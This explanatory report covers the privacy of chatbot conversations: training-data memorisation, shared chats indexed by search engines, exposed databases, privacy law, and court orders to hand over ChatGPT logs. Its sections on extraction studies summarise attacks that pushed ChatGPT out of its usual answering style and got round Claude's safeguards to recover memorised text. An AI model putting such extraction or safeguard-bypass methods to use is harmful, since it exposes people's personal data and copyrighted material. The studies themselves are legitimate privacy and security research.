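One method is to plant a secret. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, inserted made-up sentences containing random numbers into training data. After training, they ranked every possible number by how likely the model considered it, and calculated a score called exposure:

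exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values. If the planted number comes first in the ranking, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 30. If it comes halfway down, at 500 million, its exposure is 1, about what guessing would produce. The method works well for comparing training procedures because researchers know exactly what they planted and how often. It also detects a secret that the model has partly memorised but would rarely produce unprompted.

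Another method is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) used a test of this kind and found that an open model with six billion parameters had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Larger models memorised more, and models reproduced more text when given a longer opening.

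That test requires access to the training data, which commercial operators do not publish. It also assumes the attacker already has part of the passage. An attacker might know the name and date of birth of the woman with the blood test, but is unlikely to know the first 50 tokens of her message.

Membership inference is a weaker kind of leak. An attacker who already has a text tries to work out whether it was in the training data, typically by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well. This would reveal nothing new about the content of a chat, but it could matter if membership itself is sensitive, for example when a company has trained a model only on conversations from an addiction service.

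### What extraction studies have found

The early results concerned public web pages. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 were. Some of these contained real people's names, phone numbers and addresses, and in several cases the information came from just one training document.

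A model can still recite its training data after the extra training that turns a raw text generator like GPT-2 into a polite assistant. Many people had assumed this training would prevent it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found a way to make ChatGPT abandon its usual style of answering. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages, some with personal contact details. They identified the passages by matching the output against a huge collection of web text.

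Later commercial models memorised far longer texts. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 95.8% of a book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting round its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced most of the first Harry Potter novel without this step, but GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4% of it. Operators have since replaced all four models. Famous novels are copied and quoted many times on the web, so the study mostly shows that models can memorise heavily repeated text. It is weak evidence about whether they would memorise a message that someone typed once.

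Conversations with users are more likely to enter a later stage of training, often called fine-tuning, in which developers teach a model how to respond. This stage uses far less text than the first, so each example can count for more. *Extracting Alignment Data in Open Models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) showed that openly available models can reproduce material from this stage, much of it slightly reworded. It estimated that searching for matching strings of text would miss at least nine tenths of this material. This matters for private chats because a paraphrase of someone's medical history reveals as much as a quotation.

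Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects* that one person's data can change another person's privacy risk. In their experiments with small models, adding some people's personal details to the training data increased the memorisation of other people's details by up to 7.5 times. Removing one set of details could also cause the model to memorise others that had previously been safe. A user's choice to opt out may therefore raise or lower the risk for people who stayed in, and the effect is hard to predict.

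### Has anyone extracted a private chat?

None of these studies recovered a user's private conversation from a commercial chatbot. The passages they extracted came from web pages, books or datasets that the researchers could inspect.

In 2021, users of Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot made by Scatter Lab, noticed replies containing what seemed to be real names and addresses. Scatter Lab had built the chatbot from private messages that people had submitted to its relationship advice app, and the country's privacy regulator fined it about 103 million won. Lee Luda selected its replies from a database of these real messages. Because the leak came from stored text rather than from a model's parameters, deleting the right database entries would have stopped it.

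The lack of a case from a commercial language model is only moderately reassuring, because outsiders would struggle to recognise one. Researchers can search for a web page that a model recites, but if it produces a stranger's liver test results, only that person or the operator could tell whether they were real, since models easily invent such details. An operator could check for matches between a large sample of its model's output and the conversations it trained on, and publish how often they occur.

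### Removing information before and after training

The easiest remedy is to filter personal details out of conversations before training, but revealing facts can remain after names and numbers are removed. Malki and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that many technical remedies assume private information is neatly structured and easy to remove, whereas what counts as private in a conversation depends on context.

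Removing duplicates from training data addresses the main cause of memorisation. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that models trained on text without duplicates produced memorised passages about a tenth as often. Operators have reason to do this anyway, since it reduces computing time and doesn't make the model worse. But it can miss near-duplicates. If a woman describes her illness in slightly different words each week, there are no identical passages to remove, and the same facts still recur in the training data.

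The only certain way to remove a conversation from a trained model is to retrain the model without it. Malki and colleagues note that doing this for every deletion request is computationally infeasible. Machine unlearning researchers are looking for methods that need less computation. These methods usually adjust the model's parameters until it no longer reproduces the unwanted text, while trying to preserve its other abilities.

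Unlearning has often been superficial. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) tested models after unlearning and found that they still held 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average when the method was designed to preserve their general abilities. Storing the parameters less precisely, a routine way of making a model cheaper to run, raised the figure to 83%. Unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding them undid much of the change.

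Most unlearning methods require a copy of the text being removed, both to adjust the model and to check the result. An operator using one would therefore have to remove a chat from the model before deleting it from storage, or keep a copy of a conversation that the user had asked it to delete. In 2025, Malki and colleagues found no widespread commercial use of unlearning in language models.

### What differential privacy guarantees

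Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. In the usual method, the training software caps how much each example can change the parameters and adds random noise to every update. The noise hides what the model could have learned from only one example, but the model can still learn patterns that many examples share.

The formal guarantee compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record, such as the woman's chat. M is the training procedure, and S is any set of possible results, for instance all the models that would complete her name with her liver values. Training is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

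P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) in S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values are stricter. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails.

Setting ε = 1 gives a single chat strong protection. Since e^ε is then about 2.72, including her chat can make any outcome at most 2.72 times as likely as it would have been without the chat, plus δ. If a model trained without it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing her values, a model trained with it would have a chance of at most about 2.7 in 1,000. Ignoring δ, an attacker who was 50% confident at first that her chat was in the training data could become at most 73% confident, whatever he asked the model.

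A differential privacy guarantee weakens quickly when the same person appears many times in the training data. If the guarantee covers each conversation separately with ε = 1, and a user had ten conversations about her liver, the combined limit is e^10, or about 22,000, which gives her almost no protection. An operator can instead treat everything a user has written as one record, but this requires much more noise. Readers of a privacy promise therefore need to know whether it covers a conversation or a user, as well as the value of ε.

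Noise also makes models worse. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start. The guarantee had an ε of 2 and covered passages of 1,024 tokens. Google found no detectable memorisation when it prompted the model with the openings of training passages, but reported that the model was about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. An operator might accept this loss of usefulness more easily if it trained on public text in the normal way and applied differential privacy only when fine-tuning on users' chats.

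### Does the right to erasure reach the model?

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent the company relied on. Google, however, relies on its "legitimate interests" rather than consent when it uses European users' chats to improve its models, so those users would have to object to the use instead. Malki and colleagues interpret erasure as covering backups as well as live copies. Few people dispute that the right applies to conversation logs, but regulators have disagreed about whether it applies to the parameters of a trained model.

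The Hamburg data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a large language model does not store personal data. The model holds numbers that represent relationships between fragments of words, and none of those numbers relates to an identifiable person. On this view, a user can demand that a company delete her chat and stop its chatbot from producing false or private statements about her, but her rights do not extend to the model itself. The argument fits most of what a model learns, but it is harder to sustain for a passage the model can reproduce word for word, because that passage is still stored, though in an unusual format.

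In its *Opinion 28/2024*, issued in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that regulators must judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if the likelihood of extracting that data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Extraction tests and differential privacy are therefore relevant evidence for a company that wants to show its model is anonymous.

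Courts have faced a similar question in copyright law and disagreed over whether a model's parameters can contain a work. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics because the models could reproduce the lyrics. A week earlier, the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it because it did not store them. Neither case concerned privacy, and the evidence in the two cases differed.

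Even if the right applies to the model, a regulator has few good ways to enforce it for one person. Retraining a large model to remove a single blood test would be disproportionate, and a filter that blocks certain answers leaves the information in the model. Under the Board's opinion, regulators can order a company to delete an entire model as a last resort if the company trained it unlawfully. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has already made three companies delete algorithms they had built with personal data, according to King and colleagues. None of the three was a major developer of language models as of 2025.

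## How have private conversations become public?

Strangers have read people's chats in much simpler ways than extracting them from a model. In most known cases, the user pressed a button without realising who would see the result. In others, a company left a database open, a software fault mixed up two users' data, or a browser extension copied what people typed. Courts and paid reviewers also read conversations, but they are a limited audience.

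### From a shared link to a search result

Suppose the woman with the blood test wants her sister to see the chatbot's explanation. She presses "Share", and the service puts a copy of the conversation on a new web page. Anyone who has the page's address can open it without a password. The page's only protection is a random string in the address that is too long to guess.

That protection ends if someone posts the address in public. Search engines find pages with crawlers, programs that follow links from one page to the next. If the sister posts the link on a forum about liver disease, a crawler can find it, and the search engine may add the page to its index, the list it draws results from. According to Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*, a link sent privately won't appear in search results on its own, but the recipient can forward or post it. ChatGPT links from personal accounts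 work the same way, and users can't set an expiry date, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*.

Taking a page down doesn't remove copies of it. When the woman switches off her link, the original page stops working, but the search engine may keep listing the page until its crawler next visits. Any archive that saved the page still has its copy, and anyone who took a screenshot still has that. Her sister also has a separate copy in her own account if she continued the shared conversation in ChatGPT. In 2025, deleting a ChatGPT conversation didn't delete its public link, as Search Engine Journal warned. OpenAI now says on its help page that deleting the conversation also deletes the link.

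### ChatGPT conversations in Google

Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore* found from archived copies that OpenAI changed its help page on shared links between 26 and 28 April 2025. According to the earlier version, search engines did not index shared links, but according to the later one, users could choose to allow this. The window for sharing a chat had a new checkbox, "Make this chat discoverable", which was unticked by default and had a note explaining that this allowed the chat to appear in web searches.

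At the end of July, the magazine *Fast Company* reported that almost 4,500 ChatGPT conversations had appeared in Google's results, some of them about mental health and relationships. OpenAI removed the option on 31 July, about three months after the help page first mentioned it, and began working to get the chats out of search engines. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called the option a "short-lived experiment" that gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident.

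404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reports that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 of the indexed chats, far more than the first count found. They included what appeared to be confidential contracts, accounts of relationship trouble, and many requests for LinkedIn posts.

Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reported that OpenAI had cleared nearly 50,000 chats from Google's index, but that 110,000 remained in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. The Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, said it would probably honour a request from OpenAI to exclude them, but that OpenAI had not made one. These copies are harder to find by chance than Google results because readers need to know the address. A researcher later found more than 130,000 chats in the archive, including some from Claude and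 Grok, according to 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats*.

Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences*, thought it was reasonable for users to misunderstand the checkbox, though some commentators found it clear. To understand the box, users had to know that anyone with a secret address can open the page, and that "web searches" meant Google rather than a search within ChatGPT. Many people also skip any question that interrupts what they are doing. Willison's best point is that hardly anyone who shares a chat wants it in Google, so a user could sensibly conclude that the box meant something else. Some of the 100,000 presumably did want an audience, but the counts don't distinguish them from people who made a mistake.

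### Claude's shared links in 2026

In July 2026, Reddit users found that a particular Google search brought up shared Claude conversations. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* put the number at 200 or more. Nolan (2026) reports in *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* that some contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets.

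Some shared Claude chats seem to have appeared in Google's search results because one instruction to search engines interfered with another. A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers not to open certain pages. It can also send a "noindex" instruction with a page, which tells search engines not to list it. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* (2026) found on 27 July that Claude's shared pages had both. Because robots.txt kept Google's crawler from opening the pages, the crawler could not read the noindex instruction. Google can list a page it has never opened if another site links to it, and anyone who clicks on the result can then read the chat. This explanation is likely but unproven, because the noindex instruction may have been added only after the chats appeared.

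Anthropic replied that search engines can find a shared chat only if someone has posted the link where crawlers can see it. MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* notes that Anthropic had given *Forbes* much the same answer about an earlier case. Posted links may explain how Google learned the addresses, but not why it listed pages that Anthropic wanted left out.

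The conversations soon disappeared from Google's results, but many of the links still worked for anyone who had them. "Artifacts", the documents and small apps that people make in Claude, remained searchable longer. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) found business plans and planning documents for a clinical trial among them. A user who stops sharing a chat has to unpublish its artifacts separately. Members of Anthropic's Team and Enterprise business plans avoid most of this exposure because they can't create public links to chats.

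### What 100,000 shared conversations contained

The leaked links let researchers examine what people had exposed. For *Chatbot Confessions* (2026), published in the *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues gathered 123,961 links to shared chats from search engines and web archives in August 2025. They retrieved 102,627 of the chats and analysed 100,342, of which 87,035 came from ChatGPT, 10,736 from Gemini and 2,571 from Copilot. They kept only what users had typed, because a chatbot's reply may contain an invented email address as an example.

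Software first searched the text for details with a fixed format, such as phone numbers, and replaced each with a coded placeholder. A language model then looked for details without a fixed format, such as a mention of an illness or an employer. The researchers ran this model on their own computer to avoid sharing the chats further. The model sorted each disclosure into one of 12 categories and scored how sensitive it was, how directly it identified someone, and whether the user had given the detail itself or only referred to it.

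The model found 9,623 disclosures in 8,131 conversations (8.1% of the total). The share was 7.0% for ChatGPT, 9.8% for Gemini and 36.8% for Copilot, so the overall figure depends heavily on how many chats came from each service. The most common categories were location (3,485 disclosures) and profile details such as names and jobs (2,217). Financial details (447), health (327) and passwords or other access credentials (250) were much less common.

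The model rated 76% of these disclosures low-risk, a rating the scoring rules reserve for users who refer to something sensitive without giving the actual detail. It rated 1,984 as high-risk and 247 as critical, a level meant for things like working passwords and identifiable health records, so at most one conversation in 400 contained a critical disclosure. Some of the high ratings are too severe, because the rules count even a question about the format of Social Security numbers as high-risk.

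Three privacy experts checked the model's work on 200 conversations and found private details in 100 of them. The model flagged 69 of those 100, and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 100. It flagged about twice as many locations as the experts did, often because it counted city names as private, and it missed many job titles and employers.

These error rates can't be used to correct the 8.1% figure, because the 200 chats can't have been typical of the rest. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of harmless chats in the whole collection, false alarms alone would have pushed the total above 8.1%. Mollaeefar and colleagues consider their figure a lower bound. They left out uploaded files and the chatbots' replies, and their categories omitted religion, political opinion and sexual orientation. People also probably share their less private chats. Nobody else can check the results, because the researchers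 withheld their collection method and planned to delete the data to protect the people in it.

Of the 2,036 longest conversations, 20% contained a disclosure, about 2.5 times the rate in shorter ones. But longer conversations have more messages, so each message may be no more likely to contain a disclosure. In these long conversations, 60% of disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation. People may have become less cautious as they went on, but Mollaeefar and colleagues acknowledge that users may simply have described a problem first and given the specifics later.

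### Meta's public feed

In Meta's AI app, users could publish a conversation on a feed that anyone could browse. In June 2025, people posted text conversations, audio clips and images there, seemingly by accident. The app had a button labelled "Post to feed", and by August the text beside it explained that anyone could see the post. Willison thought this wording was clear, though Meta may have rewritten it after the posts were reported in June. Horne (2026), in *Ever shared a Claude chat?*, says in Meta's defence that the users had ignored or misunderstood a disclaimer.

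If many people miss a disclaimer, the company has reason to change the design. In other chatbots, sharing usually means sending someone a link, so users accustomed to that can easily post a chat to Meta's public feed by mistake. The feed and ChatGPT's checkbox both worked as designed, so chats became public without anyone breaking in. People can avoid this kind of exposure by never sharing a chat, but that doesn't protect them from a security failure.

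### Databases without a lock

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that WotNot, a company that builds chatbots for other businesses, exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs through an unprotected cloud system. When the leak became public in December 2024, news reports described the material as files that people had sent to businesses through chatbots, including passports, medical records and CVs, so the 340,000 were probably files rather than conversations. WotNot took about two months to close the leak after researchers first warned it.

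In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the Chinese chatbot developer DeepSeek had left a database on the internet that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of records, including chat histories and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed it within about an hour of hearing from Wiz, but Wiz thought others had probably found it too because it was so easy to find.

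A larger case emerged in early 2026, involving Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that passes users' questions to other companies' models. The app's maker had misconfigured its database, so outsiders could read it. A researcher told 404 Media that he could reach about 300 million messages, some about suicide, from more than 25 million users. The company fixed the fault within hours of his report. Neither WotNot nor Chat & Ask AI is a large model developer, so the security of a company such as OpenAI did not protect the exposed data.

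In all three cases, researchers found the exposed data and reported it. None has led to publicly confirmed fraud or blackmail, but a thief who copied the data before the researchers found it would have had no reason to disclose the theft.

### Someone else's chat in the sidebar

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI traced the problem to open-source software that fetched users' data from temporary storage. The software sent different users' requests over the same connections, one after another. If the system cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed on the connection and could go to the next request, even one from a different user.

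OpenAI took ChatGPT offline to fix the fault. It said that users might also have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation, and that the fault might have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. These details included names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. Users could not choose whose data they saw, so the fault was much less useful to a criminal than an open database.

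### Extensions that copy prompts

A browser extension can read a chat on the user's screen, where neither encryption nor the chatbot operator's security protects it. In December 2025, the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension with more than six million Chrome users, had been copying conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots since an update in July.

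By design, the extension added its own code to the chatbot's web page, intercepted prompts and replies, and sent them to its publisher's servers, even when the user had switched the VPN off. Browsers update extensions automatically, so people who had installed it before July began having their chats collected without doing anything new. The publisher mentioned in its privacy policy that it collected AI prompts and shared data with an affiliated company for marketing analysis.

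### From exposure to personal risk

These incidents have mostly established that outsiders could read the chats. For that to cause harm, someone would have to find a particular chat, connect it to a person and act on it. In The Irish Times' *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (2025), the adviser Pradeep Sanyal warns that exposure could damage reputations, bring regulatory scrutiny and even endanger people's safety. These harms are plausible. In one archived chat, a user asked for a story attacking Egypt's president, and Digital Digging thought the chat's contents could identify the user.

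Some harm would also be hard to trace to a shared chat. The owner of an emptied cryptocurrency wallet would know about the theft, but perhaps not how it began. If an employer rejected a job applicant after finding her chat about depression, she would probably never learn why. The lack of proven cases is therefore only weak evidence that exposure is harmless.

The number of incidents doesn't measure an individual user's risk. ChatGPT had more than a billion users by Willison's count, so 100,000 indexed chats come to about one for every 10,000 users, but almost nobody faced that average risk. Users who had never shared a chat could not have appeared in those search results, while those who had ticked the box and posted the link were likely to. Message counts don't measure individual risk either, because a single heavy user may account for thousands of messages.

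The list of incidents is also incomplete, and nobody can measure how much is missing. Researchers can easily find shared links that search engines list, but not a database theft that went undetected or a fault that no user reported. More incidents in a given year may mean that security got worse, that more people used chatbots, or that more researchers went looking.

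## What legal protection do conversations have?

Privacy laws restrict what an operator may do with conversations for its own purposes. They help much less when a court, the police or an opponent in a lawsuit demands the records, and American courts have only begun to decide when a user can refuse.

### European rules on using conversations

The GDPR covers almost everything an operator does with a European user's chats. A company has to specify its purposes when it collects personal data, and it may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. Whether a new purpose is compatible depends partly on how closely it is linked to the original one, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect the person. Explaining a woman's liver test results to her and training a model on her message are different purposes, so the operator has to justify each.

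Each purpose also needs one of six lawful bases. An operator can usually rely on its contract with the user to justify answering. Google relies on its legitimate interests to justify training, so it must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the user's rights do not outweigh it. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board accepted that AI developers can use this basis in principle, but it told regulators to consider what people could reasonably expect. Someone who never saw the notice about training may well not expect their conversations to be used for it.

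Stricter rules apply to "special categories" of data, which include health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion and political opinions. Companies may not process this data unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one. The most obvious exception is explicit consent. A user who pastes in a blood test clearly wants an answer, but it is much harder to argue that she has explicitly consented to its use in training.

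The EU's Court of Justice has read this rule broadly. In 2022 it held that data can fall into a special category even if they reveal the sensitive fact only indirectly, as when the name of someone's partner suggests their sexual orientation. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. Conversation logs routinely mix the two. A strict reading would make it unlawful to train on most European users' chats without explicit consent, but regulators have not applied the rule that strictly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the rule for sensitive data that remain in AI training sets despite efforts to keep them out.

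### What regulators have done

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has pursued OpenAI the furthest. It blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, days after a fault showed users the titles of strangers' chats, and let it return four weeks later. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had not been open enough with users, had not notified the regulator of the March 2023 breach, and had no proper age checks.

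OpenAI appealed the fine, calling it disproportionate at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period. In March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the fine, which had been the best-known European penalty against a chatbot operator. But the changes OpenAI made in 2023 to get ChatGPT back online helped users more than the fine would have.

The Garante has also acted against smaller services. It fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million in 2025. In January 2025 it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data after the company claimed that European law did not apply to it. South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had sent the text of prompts to a company in Beijing without users' consent.

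In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company breaks its privacy promises. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how the companies use or share what people tell the chatbots. The orders requested information and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. Users can also sue operators, and some have done so over outside reviewers and tracking code.

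### California's rights to see, delete and limit

Unlike the GDPR, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) generally doesn't require a company to have a lawful basis before it uses someone's data. The company has to disclose what it does with the data, keep that use reasonably necessary and proportionate, and respond when people exercise their rights. An operator can therefore train on Californians' chats by default and offer an opt-out.

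Californians can ask a large company for a copy of the personal information it holds about them, and ask it to correct or delete that information. The company can refuse to delete information in some cases, such as when it needs the information for security or is legally required to keep it. Californians can also stop the company from selling their information or sharing it for targeted advertising.

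People have an additional right to limit the use of sensitive personal information, such as health details, immigration status and account passwords, to what the service needs. But the right doesn't apply if the company isn't collecting the information to infer characteristics about the person. This leaves a large gap for chatbots, because an operator could argue that it trains on a chat about liver disease to improve its model's medical answers, not to learn anything about the woman who wrote it. The argument would be much weaker if the company used the same chat to choose her ads.

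The CCPA also counts the contents of people's emails and text messages as sensitive, except when the company is the intended recipient. An operator can argue that it is the intended recipient of everything a user types to its chatbot. Users can sue only over certain data breaches, and the state's attorney general and privacy agency handle other violations.

### Why HIPAA usually does not apply

Whether HIPAA, the American health privacy law, protects medical information depends on who holds it. The law covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and companies that handle patient data on their behalf. The laboratory that tested the woman's blood must follow it. When she downloads the results and pastes them into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA still protects the laboratory's copy but not the chatbot operator's.

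The same model can fall under HIPAA when a hospital provides it. If the hospital offers patients a chatbot and signs the required contract with the operator, the operator has to protect what patients type there. The hospital's chatbot may look almost identical to the public version, so patients can easily assume, wrongly, that HIPAA covers both.

Other laws offer some protection. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of giving Facebook and other advertisers health information it had promised to keep private. Washington state's My Health My Data Act requires companies outside HIPAA to get consent before they collect health data beyond what a requested service needs, and it lets consumers sue. But most of these laws concern what companies choose to do with data, and they allow court-ordered disclosures.

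### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission, and other publishers and authors brought similar suits. The publishers also argue that ChatGPT reproduces their articles in its answers, and they wanted to see those answers to prove it. American courts allow this through discovery, in which each side has to give the other relevant evidence before trial.

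On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers suing OpenAI feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get round a paywall would delete the evidence. The order covered consumer accounts and most developers' traffic, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers who had arranged for OpenAI to store nothing. For more than four months, OpenAI kept conversations that users had deleted and temporary chats it had promised to erase within 30 days.

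OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The company went back to its normal deletion schedule but kept a limited set of the logs it had already preserved in separate storage for the litigation. The users whose chats were preserved were not parties to the case and the court did not consult them, so a user who deleted a chat in June 2025 had no way to stop OpenAI from keeping it.

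### Twenty million conversations

The publishers then asked for copies of the conversations, proposing a sample of more than 1.4 billion in May 2025. In July they asked the court to order OpenAI to hand over 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers agreed. They chose the conversations from a list that showed dates and other basic details but not the text. According to Anderson Kill, an American law firm, the sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and left out temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats.

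In October 2025 OpenAI offered to search the sample of 20 million conversations and hand over only those connected to the plaintiffs' works. The publishers wanted all 20 million, and Wang agreed with them. On 7 November, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to produce the logs within seven days of finishing its de-identification work, and told both sides to keep discussing further ways to protect users.

In the best case against the order, its objection of December 2025, OpenAI (2025) argued that de-identification removes names, contact details and identifying numbers but leaves private facts about people's money, immigration status or work. It pointed out that the court had protected the Times's own ChatGPT logs from disclosure while ordering OpenAI to hand over those of people with no part in the dispute. It also cited the publishers' estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations bore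 specifically on their claims, which is 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million.

The court found that conversations unrelated to the Times were still relevant to OpenAI's main defence, fair use. This exception in American copyright law depends partly on what a product is for, and those conversations can help show that people mostly use ChatGPT for things that have nothing to do with the newspaper. OpenAI proposed proving this with software that sorts chats by topic without showing anyone the text. That would have protected users better, but the publishers would have had to trust their opponent's software.

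District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. According to the legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider, he accepted that it was enough to reduce the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, remove identifying details, and restrict how the parties could use the evidence through a protective order. He also held that a court need not choose the least intrusive method. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secret wiretaps, but Stein thought the privacy interests in that case were far greater, because ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and nobody disputed that it had stored them lawfully.

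Stein could overturn Wang's rulings only if she had made a clear mistake or misapplied the law. He found that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. Under that standard, another judge in Wang's place could have ruled differently and also been upheld.

If the total was 20 billion conversations, the sample contained one in 1,000, so any single conversation was unlikely to be included. A heavy user with 500 conversations would have had a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of at least one being included. The readers, however, were lawyers and experts bound by a court order, so this exposure was very different from a chat appearing in Google.

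### Eighty-eight million more

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the logs predate OpenAI's filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing books and articles, so they were more likely to contain copied text. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the logs as recently discovered and anonymous. Wang left the privacy safeguards to a confidential meeting between the parties, so users can't find out what the safeguards are.

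In July the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They accused the company of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, some after the court had ordered it to preserve them, and of removing so much from the 20 million sampled logs that they were "unusable". They also alleged that OpenAI had hidden for two years that it could search its logs for their articles. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. This is one side's account, but if it is right, many users' chats went to the publishers' lawyers without helping either side's case much.

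The central question of fair use remains open. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the parties asked Stein in September to decide it without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups in November.

### When a defendant asks a chatbot about his case

The law keeps some conversations out of evidence, even when they are relevant, because it is important that people can confide in each other. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The related work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit, such as a lawyer's notes on strategy. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York had to decide whether either protection covered exchanges with a chatbot.

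Prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he received a subpoena and learned that he was a target, he used the consumer version of Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, including things his lawyers had told him. He later shared the reports with his lawyers. FBI agents who searched his home seized devices containing about 31 documents that recorded his exchanges with Claude, and his lawyers claimed privilege over all the documents.

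In *Memorandum*, Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim that Heppner's exchanges with Claude were privileged. Claude is not a lawyer, so these were not exchanges between a client and a lawyer. They were not confidential either, because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs, trained on them and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff thought the remaining requirement, that Heppner was seeking legal advice, was a closer question. But Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged.

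Rakoff rejected the work-product claim for a similar reason. In his view, the doctrine protects lawyers' thinking, and Heppner had prepared the documents on his own initiative. Heppner's lawyers conceded that the documents had affected their strategy but did not reflect it when he prepared them.

Rakoff's point about confidentiality could apply the most widely, but it is also the least convincing. Most email providers reserve some right to disclose messages, yet a client's email to a lawyer is still privileged. Rakoff also cited Stein's January ruling to support the idea that users lack substantial privacy interests in chats they voluntarily give to an operator. But Stein was considering de-identified logs under a protective order, whereas the government had Heppner's own documents with his name attached. *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (Mukhi, Kolodner and colleagues,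 2026) notes that Rakoff didn't consider whether Heppner had opted out of training, or whether anyone at Anthropic would have read the chats.

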